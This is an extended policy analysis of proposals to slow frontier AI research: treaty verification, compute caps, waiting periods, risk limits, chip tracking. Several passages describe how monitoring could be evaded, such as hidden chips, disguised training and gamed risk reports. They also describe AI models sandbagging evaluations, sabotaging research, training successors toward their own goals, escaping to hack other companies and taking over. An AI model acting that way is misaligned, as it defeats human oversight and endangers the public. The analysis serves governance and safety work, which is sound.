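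The last method is to look for the results of secret research instead of the researchers. Inspectors compare the code for each reported training run above 10²² FLOP with the whitelist, probably by automated means. An unapproved technique would be evidence of forbidden research. This makes it hard to test a new method at scale on monitored chips, which matters because a method that succeeds in small models may fail in large ones. The check misses runs below 10²² FLOP and anything on hidden chips. MIRI suggests extending it to all monitored chips, which would close much of the gap below 10²² FLOP.

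These methods would probably expose an attempt to run a whole frontier laboratory in secret. A small theoretical group could escape all of them, and the result would then depend on whether it could also get enough hardware to use its findings. The team has since focused more on hardware. Up to September 2026, the later posts listed on MIRI's technical governance blog were largely about verifying how people use chips, and none had a title about verifying limits on research.

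### Secret state programmes

A government that wanted to cheat could hide chips before the agreement took effect. MIRI's post gives a personal guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, and suggests that this is probably too few to be a major concern, though hard to predict. But at the report's assumed speeds, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day and 10²⁶, about the size of the largest recent training runs, in roughly four months.

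The cheating government would have trouble using its chips that way, because a cluster of 10,000 draws a lot of power and intelligence agencies could probably find it. The government would have to spread the chips over many small sites and train across slow connections. The draft restricts research into this kind of training for that reason, and how well it already works matters a great deal. The hidden stock would also shrink as chips broke, because the government couldn't replace them.

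Other governments would meanwhile know less and less about what a hidden project might have achieved. MIRI considers letting the international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project to find out, using only as many chips as a cheat might have. But the authorities would then be doing the dangerous research themselves, even though there may be no hidden project to keep up with. MIRI leaves the question to the negotiators.

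If China or the United States cheated, the council could hardly punish it, since the accused would have a veto. The other country would have to act alone. MIRI expects leaders who fear extinction to threaten to destroy any AI infrastructure they can't verify, and calls the result "verification at gunpoint". Such a threat might deter cheating. But both countries have nuclear weapons, and a mistaken accusation could start the kind of war the agreement should help to avoid.

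### People and countries outside the agreement

Researchers might move to a country that hasn't joined. In a post on such countries, MIRI acknowledges that even a few researchers could make a large difference to a small programme. Members would forbid their citizens and companies to assist banned research anywhere, so a researcher who left could face arrest on returning home. They would discourage experts with sensitive knowledge from travelling to certain countries, and pay former AI developers to take up safer research, which would make them more expensive for anyone else to hire. This is a sensible combination of threats and rewards, but it would have little influence on people who never intend to return or who were already citizens of a non-member state.

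A reader of MIRI's post on covert projects asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from hiring AI researchers and buying up unwanted chips. The reply was that people would still buy chips legally to run existing models, that governments would pursue smugglers, and that few people have the necessary skills, though it described the problem as "non-trivial".

Hardware gives the members their strongest influence over other countries. A coalition that includes the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly all production of advanced chips. It could refuse to sell them to non-members, who would be left with old chips that gradually wore out. MIRI also proposes incentives for joining, such as access to the members' computing clusters and technical help for poorer countries, and penalties for staying out, such as import bans on AI services from non-members.

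A non-member country with few chips could still do research. MIRI accepts that better algorithms in non-member states might eventually cancel the coalition's hardware advantage, but thinks a country with few chips would need many years to get that far. The estimate is plausible for the kind of AI that people build now, but it would not hold if a discovery made large clusters unnecessary. Members would have to know about the discovery to respond, and they could then use only persuasion, sanctions and force.

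An agreement would need both leading countries, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues think that if these two stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next most advanced country would probably catch up in a couple of years, and that a halt by the United States alone would gain much less time.

### Abuse of power and lost benefits

The agreement would require every member government to identify its AI researchers, monitor their work and punish those who break the rules. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that members might consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as crimes against humanity. They accept that authoritarian governments could misuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology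 in the world. They propose narrow legal authority, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards.

The comparison is fair if somebody is likely to build a controllable superintelligence soon. If that is still far off, the agreement gives governments new means of control now in return for protection against a distant danger. The safeguards would also be weakest where people most needed them, because if China or the United States punished a whistleblower, the complaint would go to the Executive Council, where the accused government has a veto.

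The authors also admit that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. People would keep today's models and could build specialised ones, so they would mainly lose the benefits of more capable general-purpose systems. How much that matters depends on what one expects from those systems. Someone who expects them to speed up all of medicine soon will think people would die because of the delay, whereas the authors think nobody should accept a 10% risk of extinction to get those benefits.

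The authors hope the restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, even if they had to be fairly broad within it. The hospital example suggests this is optimistic, because people in many sciences now train their own models and some of them will improve the general methods. They give no estimate of how many projects would need a ruling.

### When AI systems do the research

Most of the verification plan assumes that people do the research, because it relies on inspectors interviewing them and auditors watching them. Scher warned in his talk that the problem would be very different once AI systems did most of the work. Inspectors would then have to check whether anyone was using a capable model for AI research, which would mean monitoring inference. A data centre that serves millions of customers performs a huge number of computations, and a few of them could be used to design a better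 training algorithm. Tracing career histories and offering asylum would not work on AI systems either.

In November 2025, MIRI wrote that AI systems were not yet good enough to drive progress, but that this might soon change. There is now more evidence of such a change. Fist and colleagues report a project in which Anthropic's models outdid two human researchers, by the company's own assessment. Under the agreement, inspectors are expected to find this kind of research by watching people.

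This is a problem for the draft, which lets people keep running whatever models exist when it takes effect. If it had taken effect in 2025, those models could have done little research on their own. A later agreement would leave more capable models in use, with the weights of some on private computers around the world. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on inference would have to be more invasive, and give this as a reason to stop early.

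### The missing political will

Scher and colleagues concede that no government is ready to sign such an agreement. In 2025 they wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), who republished the proposal under the same title in conference proceedings that July, still say that the political will does not exist. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, though advances in AI could make it less effective.

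MIRI's *Summary*, a May 2026 outline of the treaty, notes that governments often seem unwilling to adopt a policy until they suddenly do, perhaps after an alarming accident. In the meantime, it suggests a gradual approach. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin to track chips and research at home. Later they would tell each other about large training runs and test verification methods. They would negotiate binding limits on training and research only after these steps.

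Countries have usually arrived at arms control in stages, but AI research would continue throughout the early ones. A note to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends against smaller first steps that leave this research running, on the grounds that the situation may not become much clearer before it is too late. The MIRI team works on such steps anyway, in case governments prefer them. With each year spent on the early stages, governments would likely face better algorithms, more chips to find, and AI systems that can do more of the research themselves.

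## The case for slowing AI research inside the leading companies

MIRI's treaty would have officials track AI researchers around the world. A less ambitious group of proposals would regulate only the few companies that build the most capable models. These companies have most of the chips that can be used to test new methods at full scale, and they have the newest AI systems to help with the work. A government could limit how much compute they use for research, or which AI systems they use for it, without making any idea illegal. Professors could still publish whatever they liked, and the companies' own researchers could still think about any method, though they would have fewer chips to test it on.

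Slowing AI research inside the leading companies would slow software progress without halting it, because people elsewhere would keep working. The AI Futures Project, which has worked out the idea in most detail, expects Chinese developers to slow down too, because they train their models partly on the output of American ones (distillation) and would have fewer American algorithms to steal.

### The open letter and Amodei's essays

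*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from AI company employees, calls for an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development, but leaves open when to use them.

Amodei went further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face attack also worried him. He thought a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, using a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

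Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI soon did the same. Amodei acknowledged that some agreements between companies are legally difficult without government support. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that, because laws take time, he wanted companies to work on voluntary standards in the meantime.

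Amodei's November essay is mostly about legislation. He outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, so they could not avoid the rules by keeping a model to themselves. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but it would have to follow a defined procedure.

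The speed limit is a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could make the period much longer. Amodei favours pacing by holding back models that reach certain levels of capability until safety and security have improved to match. The risk assessments, tests and evaluators would help the government notice when a company exceeded a limit, but they would not slow research by themselves.

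Anthropic has already adopted a weaker version of the waiting period. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability researchers. This reduces the number of people working on capabilities, which most of the proposals don't address.

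### A temporary pause

The AI Futures Project published four options shortly after the open letter appeared. It proposes that governments start with the simplest and work towards the more demanding ones.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those companies use only internally. A government could impose it by reserving all the companies' compute for outside customers, leaving researchers none for training or experiments. Any chips that customers didn't need would sit idle. The group thinks the government could do this with almost no preparation. It sees the pause as a stopgap until officials have rules that allow training to resume, and might skip it if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far away.

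Auditors inside each company would check that the computation it reported as customer use really was. A company could still build up training data to use after the pause. It could generate a large amount just before the pause began, or a friendly outside firm could pay for access as a customer, have the model produce the data, and send it back. AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data from others or training on records of customer use.

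### Minimum shares of compute

Under the second option, research continues with much less compute. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. It could also donate the safety share to nonprofits.

Take a company with 100 units of compute that spends half on customers and half on making its models more capable:

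| Use of compute | Before | Under the 70/25 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Serving outside customers | 50 | 70 |
| Published safety research | 0 | 25 |
| Capability research, including training | 50 | 5 |

Compute for capability research would fall by 90%, from 50 units to 5, but progress would probably fall by less. AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 units of safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 units of capability research, so the company would in effect keep 10 of its original 50. Its researchers would also drop their least promising experiments first. If the speed of research rose with the square root of compute, a cut from 50 units to 10 would leave research at about 45% of its former speed, rather than 20%. The square root is only an illustration, and researchers disagree about the real relationship.

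ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a related reason. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up most of its compute falls back fewer steps than one might expect. The rule also sets percentages, not totals, so if the company doubled its chips, its 5 units for capability research would become 10, and the extra sales would help pay for the new chips.

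Real companies may use more than half their compute for research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), an update from AI Futures Project, illustrates its plan with a company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% for customers. To raise the customers' share to 70%, such a company would have to sell more than three times as much computation. It might have to cut its prices, and smaller developers that the rule didn't cover could then use its models cheaply for their own research.

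Larsen and Dean want companies to disclose regularly how they use their compute, and an independent auditor to verify the figures. They then want a cap on the share of compute that goes to capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress they expect once AI systems do most AI research. They think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use that year to set up something more durable.

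The easiest way for a company to cheat is to label capability research as safety research. AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably tell the two apart, partly because the company knows far more about its projects than the regulator does. It proposes that the regulator instead check whether the research is published. A company that used its safety compute to find a better training method would fund all of the work and then have to share the method with its competitors.

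That removes much of the incentive to cheat, but any capability discoveries that researchers made by accident would also become public, which works against the aim of leaving other developers less to copy. A company might also keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, and results from older code would be less useful. AI Futures Project would therefore begin with a safety share of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies could keep some code secret, such as code that reveals a model's design, and ask auditors for further exceptions. The government would raise the share to 25% only once the arrangement was producing safety research without much capability progress.

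The group also considers letting companies keep safety research private. Auditors would confirm that it was safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using the results in its own models. This would keep the discoveries from competitors, but auditors would again have to distinguish safety research from other research, a judgment the publication rule was meant to avoid.

### Keeping new models out of research

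The third option limits the AI systems that help with the research. A company could use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if the model had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. The company could train a better model and sell it immediately, but its researchers would have to use an older one. Its researchers would keep all their chips. AI Futures Project recommends choosing either this rule or the minimum shares of compute, although it would allow a share for published safety research alongside this rule.

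The more each new model speeds up AI research, the more researchers lose by using one that is nine months old. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will amount to much therefore have less reason to object to the rule. Compared with the minimum shares, it would slow progress less at first and more later, when AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to serve its own goals. The public would usually have a model before the company used it for research, which would give other people some time to find its faults.

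Amodei's waiting period is a shorter version of this. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic's 14-day wait would postpone the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. The figures come from AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, and Lifland says they are very uncertain. By the same model, the six-week delay to Anthropic's next large training run gains only two or three days. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that the company's smaller-scale research is continuing.

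To enforce the third option, auditors would have to inspect a model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research. Suppose an engineer asks the newest model to speed up a program that runs both a customer chatbot and the company's experiments. The company could record this as product development, and its experiments would still run faster. Under Amodei's version, the company could also release a series of small upgrades, none "significantly" more capable than the last.

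Exceptions would create more such openings. AI Futures Project would ideally let companies use new models for testing, monitoring and safety research, but it would drop the exceptions if companies abused them. Safety researchers would then have to study new systems with older AI assistants, even though one of the main hopes for a slowdown is that better AI will help with their work.

### A maximum level of risk

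The last of the four options would limit the risk each company creates, rather than take away a particular input. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate that risk over some future period. A company whose estimate was too high would have to make a change, such as postponing a training run, withdrawing a model or improving its security. The assessors would base their estimates partly on safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. The government would combine the estimates of several assessors so that no single assessor could decide the result.

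In one example, AI Futures Project supposes that a full-speed transition from automated coding to AI that surpasses top experts at nearly everything would take a year and a half and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With risk limits, the United States might reduce that chance to 40% and stay ahead of China. The group calculates that, with three companies, this would mean limiting each one's risk of causing a takeover to roughly 1% a month. By comparison, American aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

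The limit on each company's monthly risk depends heavily on how long the transition lasts. If the monthly risks are independent, three companies that each run a 1% risk per month reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months. If the slowdown stretched the transition to 30 months, the limit would have to be about 0.6% to keep the combined risk at 40%.

The risk limit is attractive because it rewards safety directly. A company that caught a model trying to influence its successor's training would have to withdraw the model or otherwise address the problem, whereas the 70/25 rule would let the company leave the model running. The risk limit also gives companies a reason to choose slower but safer methods, and lets them move quickly when they have good evidence that doing so is safe.

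A company could try to satisfy the requirement by persuading the assessors instead of reducing the risk. It would know more about its systems than the assessors did, and could emphasise whatever evidence made those systems look safe. Nobody has a proven way to produce the required numbers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published a risk report based on access to several companies, but it contains no numerical estimates. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and keeps a separate policy.

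Officials could also abuse a system that relied so much on judgment. They might pressure assessors to find that a company they disliked was too dangerous, whereas a fixed compute share would apply to every company equally. In August, AI Futures Project thought a well-run risk limit was probably the ideal regime. Lifland now prefers caps on research compute, at least for the present, and disagrees with Amodei's preference for thresholds tied to safety and security. Lifland seems right while the science of risk assessment is so weak, because auditors can at least measure compute, even though it may be the wrong thing to measure.

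### Waiting for a danger threshold

All these rules could begin before anyone had proved that automated research was dangerous. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress proposed a conditional version, in which companies could divide their resources as they liked until they crossed a danger threshold, and would then have to shift them. This way, nobody would give up useful progress if AI research never became dangerous in the way people fear.

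It is hard to notice in time that companies have crossed the threshold. AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that companies have passed one milestone, the companies may have passed more dangerous ones. By then, the government might also have changed its mind about acting.

The two groups disagree less than this suggests. AI Futures Project is confident about aggressive pacing only from around the point it calls Automated Coder, when a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think aggressive pacing would clearly be good today, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly. But they all want to start moderate trials now, for example by requiring companies to devote 5–20% of their compute to published safety research. Auditors could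 then practise before much depended on their work.

### Input limits, safety gates and speed limits

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes the mechanisms by what the government would control. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development. Safety gates require a company to meet a standard before it goes further. Speed limits allow only a certain amount of progress at a time. The minimum shares of compute are input limits, and the maximum level of risk is a safety gate.

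By this classification, Amodei's "speed limit" is closer to an input limit. It keeps the newest models out of the research but doesn't cap progress, which could still be very fast if researchers did unexpectedly well with older models. A true speed limit would need a measure of capability that officials trusted and a decision about how much improvement to allow each year.

Leicht thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that companies could game them fairly easily. He would combine all three types in sequence. He separates pacing from safety legislation, since a government could slow progress without telling companies how to make their models safe. For that reason, he thinks pacing might appeal even to technological optimists. If AI advances too fast for institutions to cope, politicians may take much more drastic control of the industry.

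He expects the US government to try to slow AI soon, and to do it crudely if nobody has prepared a better plan. Officials might shut down a laboratory or two, forbid new models, or tell chief executives that recursive self-improvement is now banned. Yet he says practical constraints make most ways of pacing AI "almost unworkable today". His case for preparation is convincing even for people who oppose a slowdown now, because they would probably dislike an improvised one more.

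### Measuring automated research

Any rule about AI systems doing AI research requires measuring how much of it they do, and the available measures differ widely. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Both figures can be right, because research can speed up less than code output does. Much of the code may be unimportant, and experiments still have to wait for chips.

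The choice of measure would therefore determine when a conditional rule took effect. A rule triggered by a fivefold increase in code would already be in effect at Anthropic, but one triggered by fivefold faster progress would be a long way from taking effect. Anthropic has its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and said in the autumn that it had reached that threshold.

Outsiders now depend largely on what companies choose to reveal. *Being Against Handoverism*, another essay by Mowshowitz, says that Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, wants the government to obtain reports on how much of their research companies have automated. Mowshowitz also discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who hopes people can stay in control by having trustworthy AI systems monitor the others. Even that plan requires a cap on the rate of progress, and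 Barak says he doesn't know a good way to set or implement one.

Officials could also measure what the models can do. AI Futures Project suggests using a score like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and keeping some of the tests secret so that companies can't train for them. A company that wanted to avoid stricter limits might train its model to do badly on purpose. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and by having AI systems search the company's records for signs that it had trained the model to do badly.

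Most of these checks require people inside the company, so they depend heavily on embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would look at training procedures as well as finished models, check whether the company kept its promises, and report incidents. METR has assessed Anthropic's models and safety practices under an agreement made in October. But Mowshowitz writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. This seriously weakens rules on research, because an auditor who couldn't see the most secret experiments would miss the ones that mattered most.

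### Company promises and competition

Companies could adopt most of these measures without a law, but their safety policies make exceptions for competition. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer promise to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

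Such clauses are understandable, since a careful company that falls far behind may lose its influence over how others build AI. But if every company makes its caution depend on its rivals, the least careful one can set the pace for all. Amodei calls even a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic went public in November, and Reuters sees the gap between the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends and the 14 that Anthropic has adopted as a sign of how hard it is to balance safety against investors' demand for new models. OpenAI has the same problem, and said its own pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage. On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems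 may exceed human intelligence, with new safeguards at each threshold. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that they also asked for common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones.

Some people suspect that the companies have other motives. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic called for an option to slow down just after it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Scientific American reported that sceptics saw such announcements as a business strategy to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while Anthropic kept racing towards it. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, complained that the big companies were all joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement.

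The suspicion is reasonable, because the details of a rule could favour the leading companies. If a rule applied the same percentage to every company's chips, such as five per cent, the companies with the most chips would keep their advantage. That is a reason to have someone other than these companies write the rules, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. The suspicion also fits poorly with the open letter, which came from employees rather than the companies.

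### The White House, Congress and China

Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's September essay. But President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

He was more willing to accept oversight if it was voluntary. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei welcomed the accord because it encouraged the whole industry to take steps similar to embedded evaluators. But the companies have no legal duty to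 follow it, and none of these measures limits how much compute they spend on research or which models they use for it, so an auditor could confirm that a company had good internal controls while its researchers worked at full speed.

Trump's objection is strongest if China would overtake the United States during a slowdown. AI Futures Project estimates that China is about four to eight months behind, but would need about a year to catch up if the American companies stopped, because so much of its progress depends on following them. ChinaTalk similarly estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that the gap would be thirteen to fourteen months if Chinese companies couldn't follow American ones so closely. Limits on compute or automated research would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. If China came close, the American government could lift the limits. Better security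 might widen the lead, since Chinese spies may be able to steal a new model soon after an American company builds it.

This answers the objection to a short slowdown but not to a long one. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He criticises Amodei for seeming to suggest that a domestic slowdown might be enough. The Chinese reaction to Amodei's September essay was not encouraging, with the state-run newspaper Global Times calling it an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve American dominance.

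Amodei's proposals also address an older dispute about whether federal law should prevent states from regulating AI. He wants Congress to set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas, and he opposes protecting companies from lawsuits merely because they complied with the legislation. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

AI Futures Project thinks the government could require companies to slow down almost immediately, although some of the project's proposals may need an act of Congress. Leicht believes both Congress and the executive branch could soon be willing to restrain AI progress, with or without a deal with China, if incidents continue or the speed of development alarms politicians. Amodei describes his five principles as an early outline of possible legislation, and Leicht notes that someone still has to write the bill.

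## The case for preparing and defending without a slowdown

A slowdown needs rules that nobody has yet written, and many people doubt that the danger justifies one. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of their report for the Institute for Progress, say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They think governments can do a good deal without settling that question, if they choose measures that would be worth having even if the danger proved small. The Institute for Progress selected its recommendations by five criteria:

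1. The measure targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely.
4. It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It does not create a regulator whose powers someone is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

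This position differs from the others mainly in its criterion about cost. A stockpile of respirators is useful in a natural pandemic, and better software security keeps out ordinary criminals. A cap on research compute would have few such benefits if automated research turned out to be harmless. Some of the Institute's recommendations cost more than the term "low-regret" suggests. It wants tighter limits on sales of chipmaking machines to China, where the Dutch manufacturer ASML expects to earn about 20% of its revenue this year, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

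### Which losses governments could reverse

Some of these measures buy no time at once, but keep governments able to restrain AI later. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks what could take that ability away. Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped write its draft treaty, lists fifteen developments and rates how easily governments could reverse each one:

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
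| Reversible | Ways to defeat the monitoring of chips; political influence of AI companies; states refusing international verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; training spread over many small sites; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI and heavier use of inference; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of AI that can run without people |

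The table in the paper also marks which developments cause or aggravate others. For example, losing track of chips makes algorithmic progress more harmful to a restraint regime, because there is more unmonitored hardware to run the better methods on.

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. He thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model. He also calls this software progress almost impossible to reverse, but gives no separate argument for that claim. One reason to agree is that officials can confiscate an undeclared chip or wait for it to wear out, while a method that halves the compute needed for training keeps working for everyone who knows it.

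The rating therefore concerns progress that has already happened. Governments might still be able to prevent the next discovery, and Barnett thinks they would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. A dangerous model is hard to get rid of for a similar reason. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips. Even if a government deleted every copy, it might be unable to prove this to a rival.

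Tracking chips can delay the point at which better algorithms make a training limit ineffective, though it can't undo those algorithms. Suppose the largest cluster that inspectors don't know about has 1,000 chips, and better tracking would have kept it to 100. With only 100 chips, its owner would need algorithms ten times as efficient to train the same model in the same time. Algorithms would take about two years to improve that much at the slowest rate Barnett cites, and about seven months at the fastest.

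Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first that can speed up AI research dangerously. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, since they may recognise a point of no return only after passing it.

### Finding chips and checking their use

The Institute for Progress wants American chipmakers to identify their customers and the Commerce Department to record them in a registry. Barnett would also discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power over the internet instead. The chips would then stay in a few large data centres.

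A registry of sales can't show where a chip goes afterwards. Erich Grunewald, who studies compute governance, describes the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company legally imports chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

Location checks are meant to catch this. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A reply that arrives within two milliseconds can't have come from more than 300 kilometres away. A late reply is ambiguous, because a slow network could also have caused the delay. The method has worked in a demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips. Barnett would require that new chips work only if they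 prove their location, because a smuggler could otherwise switch the check off.

Congress is close to requiring something like this. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to make exporters equip advanced chips with location tracking or another way of monitoring the inventory. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But Nvidia has said it will require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing power, known as "neoclouds", to use software that can track its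 processors.

The act covers only exported chips, and Barnett notes that most AI chips are in American data centres. American officials can find those fairly easily, but tracking exports would do little to assure China that the United States was keeping its side of an agreement.

All of this is easier while a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Barnett wants export controls on chipmaking equipment to preserve that concentration. At a minimum, he would allow exports only to countries likely to accept verification later.

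Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. Like MIRI, the Institute suggests rerunning some of the declared computations and measuring a data centre's power consumption, since large training runs tend to produce synchronised peaks. It also suggests that both sides could let a trusted AI system read confidential records, report only whether anyone had broken the agreement, and then wipe its memory.

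None of these methods is mature. An operator might disguise training by making its power use look like inference. Few people are working on such problems; the Institute's optimistic count is barely 50 worldwide. The Institute proposes a consortium of government and industry that would give competing teams small clusters and have them make mock agreements. The teams would win prizes for cheating without being caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. The Institute warns that if this research fails, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing", because governments that couldn't tell permitted work from forbidden work might have to shut down whole data centres.

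Officials also need warning that AI is taking over AI research. The Institute wants companies to publish how often people review work delegated to AI, how they divide their compute, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. It would keep these disclosures voluntary. It would have Congress protect whistleblowers and require companies to disclose only their risk management, incidents and the behaviour they train their models to follow. Barnett would also make reports on capabilities and hardware stocks compulsory. That seems better suited to an early warning, because a company about to automate its research would have the strongest reasons to keep quiet. Existing law does little to help. The Institute says that neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to disclose that one of its internal models had reached the open internet and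 hacked other companies.

### A longer lead

A country that is far ahead can stop to test a model or fix its security without being overtaken. The Institute therefore wants to widen the American lead over China, mainly through hardware. It estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI computing power, but only about a tenfold advantage in the computing power that each country can use.

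It attributes the difference to four gaps. The US government has approved sales of some powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, and has done too little against smuggling. The government also doesn't enforce rules meant to stop foreign factories from making chips for Chinese front companies, and it has let Chinese developers rent the best chips abroad. The White House says Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, which the Institute calls the best Chinese model, on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

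The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access addresses the last gap. The Vanguard USA reports that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. Two more bills in the defence package go further. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking machines, and then impose controls on foreign companies. Lawmakers have softened the Match Act, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

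The bills could still change. In November, the Trump administration had given lawmakers comments on them but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to have a related measure removed from the defence bill. How much a chip shortage slows Chinese research, as well as training runs, depends on how much computing power researchers need to find better methods.

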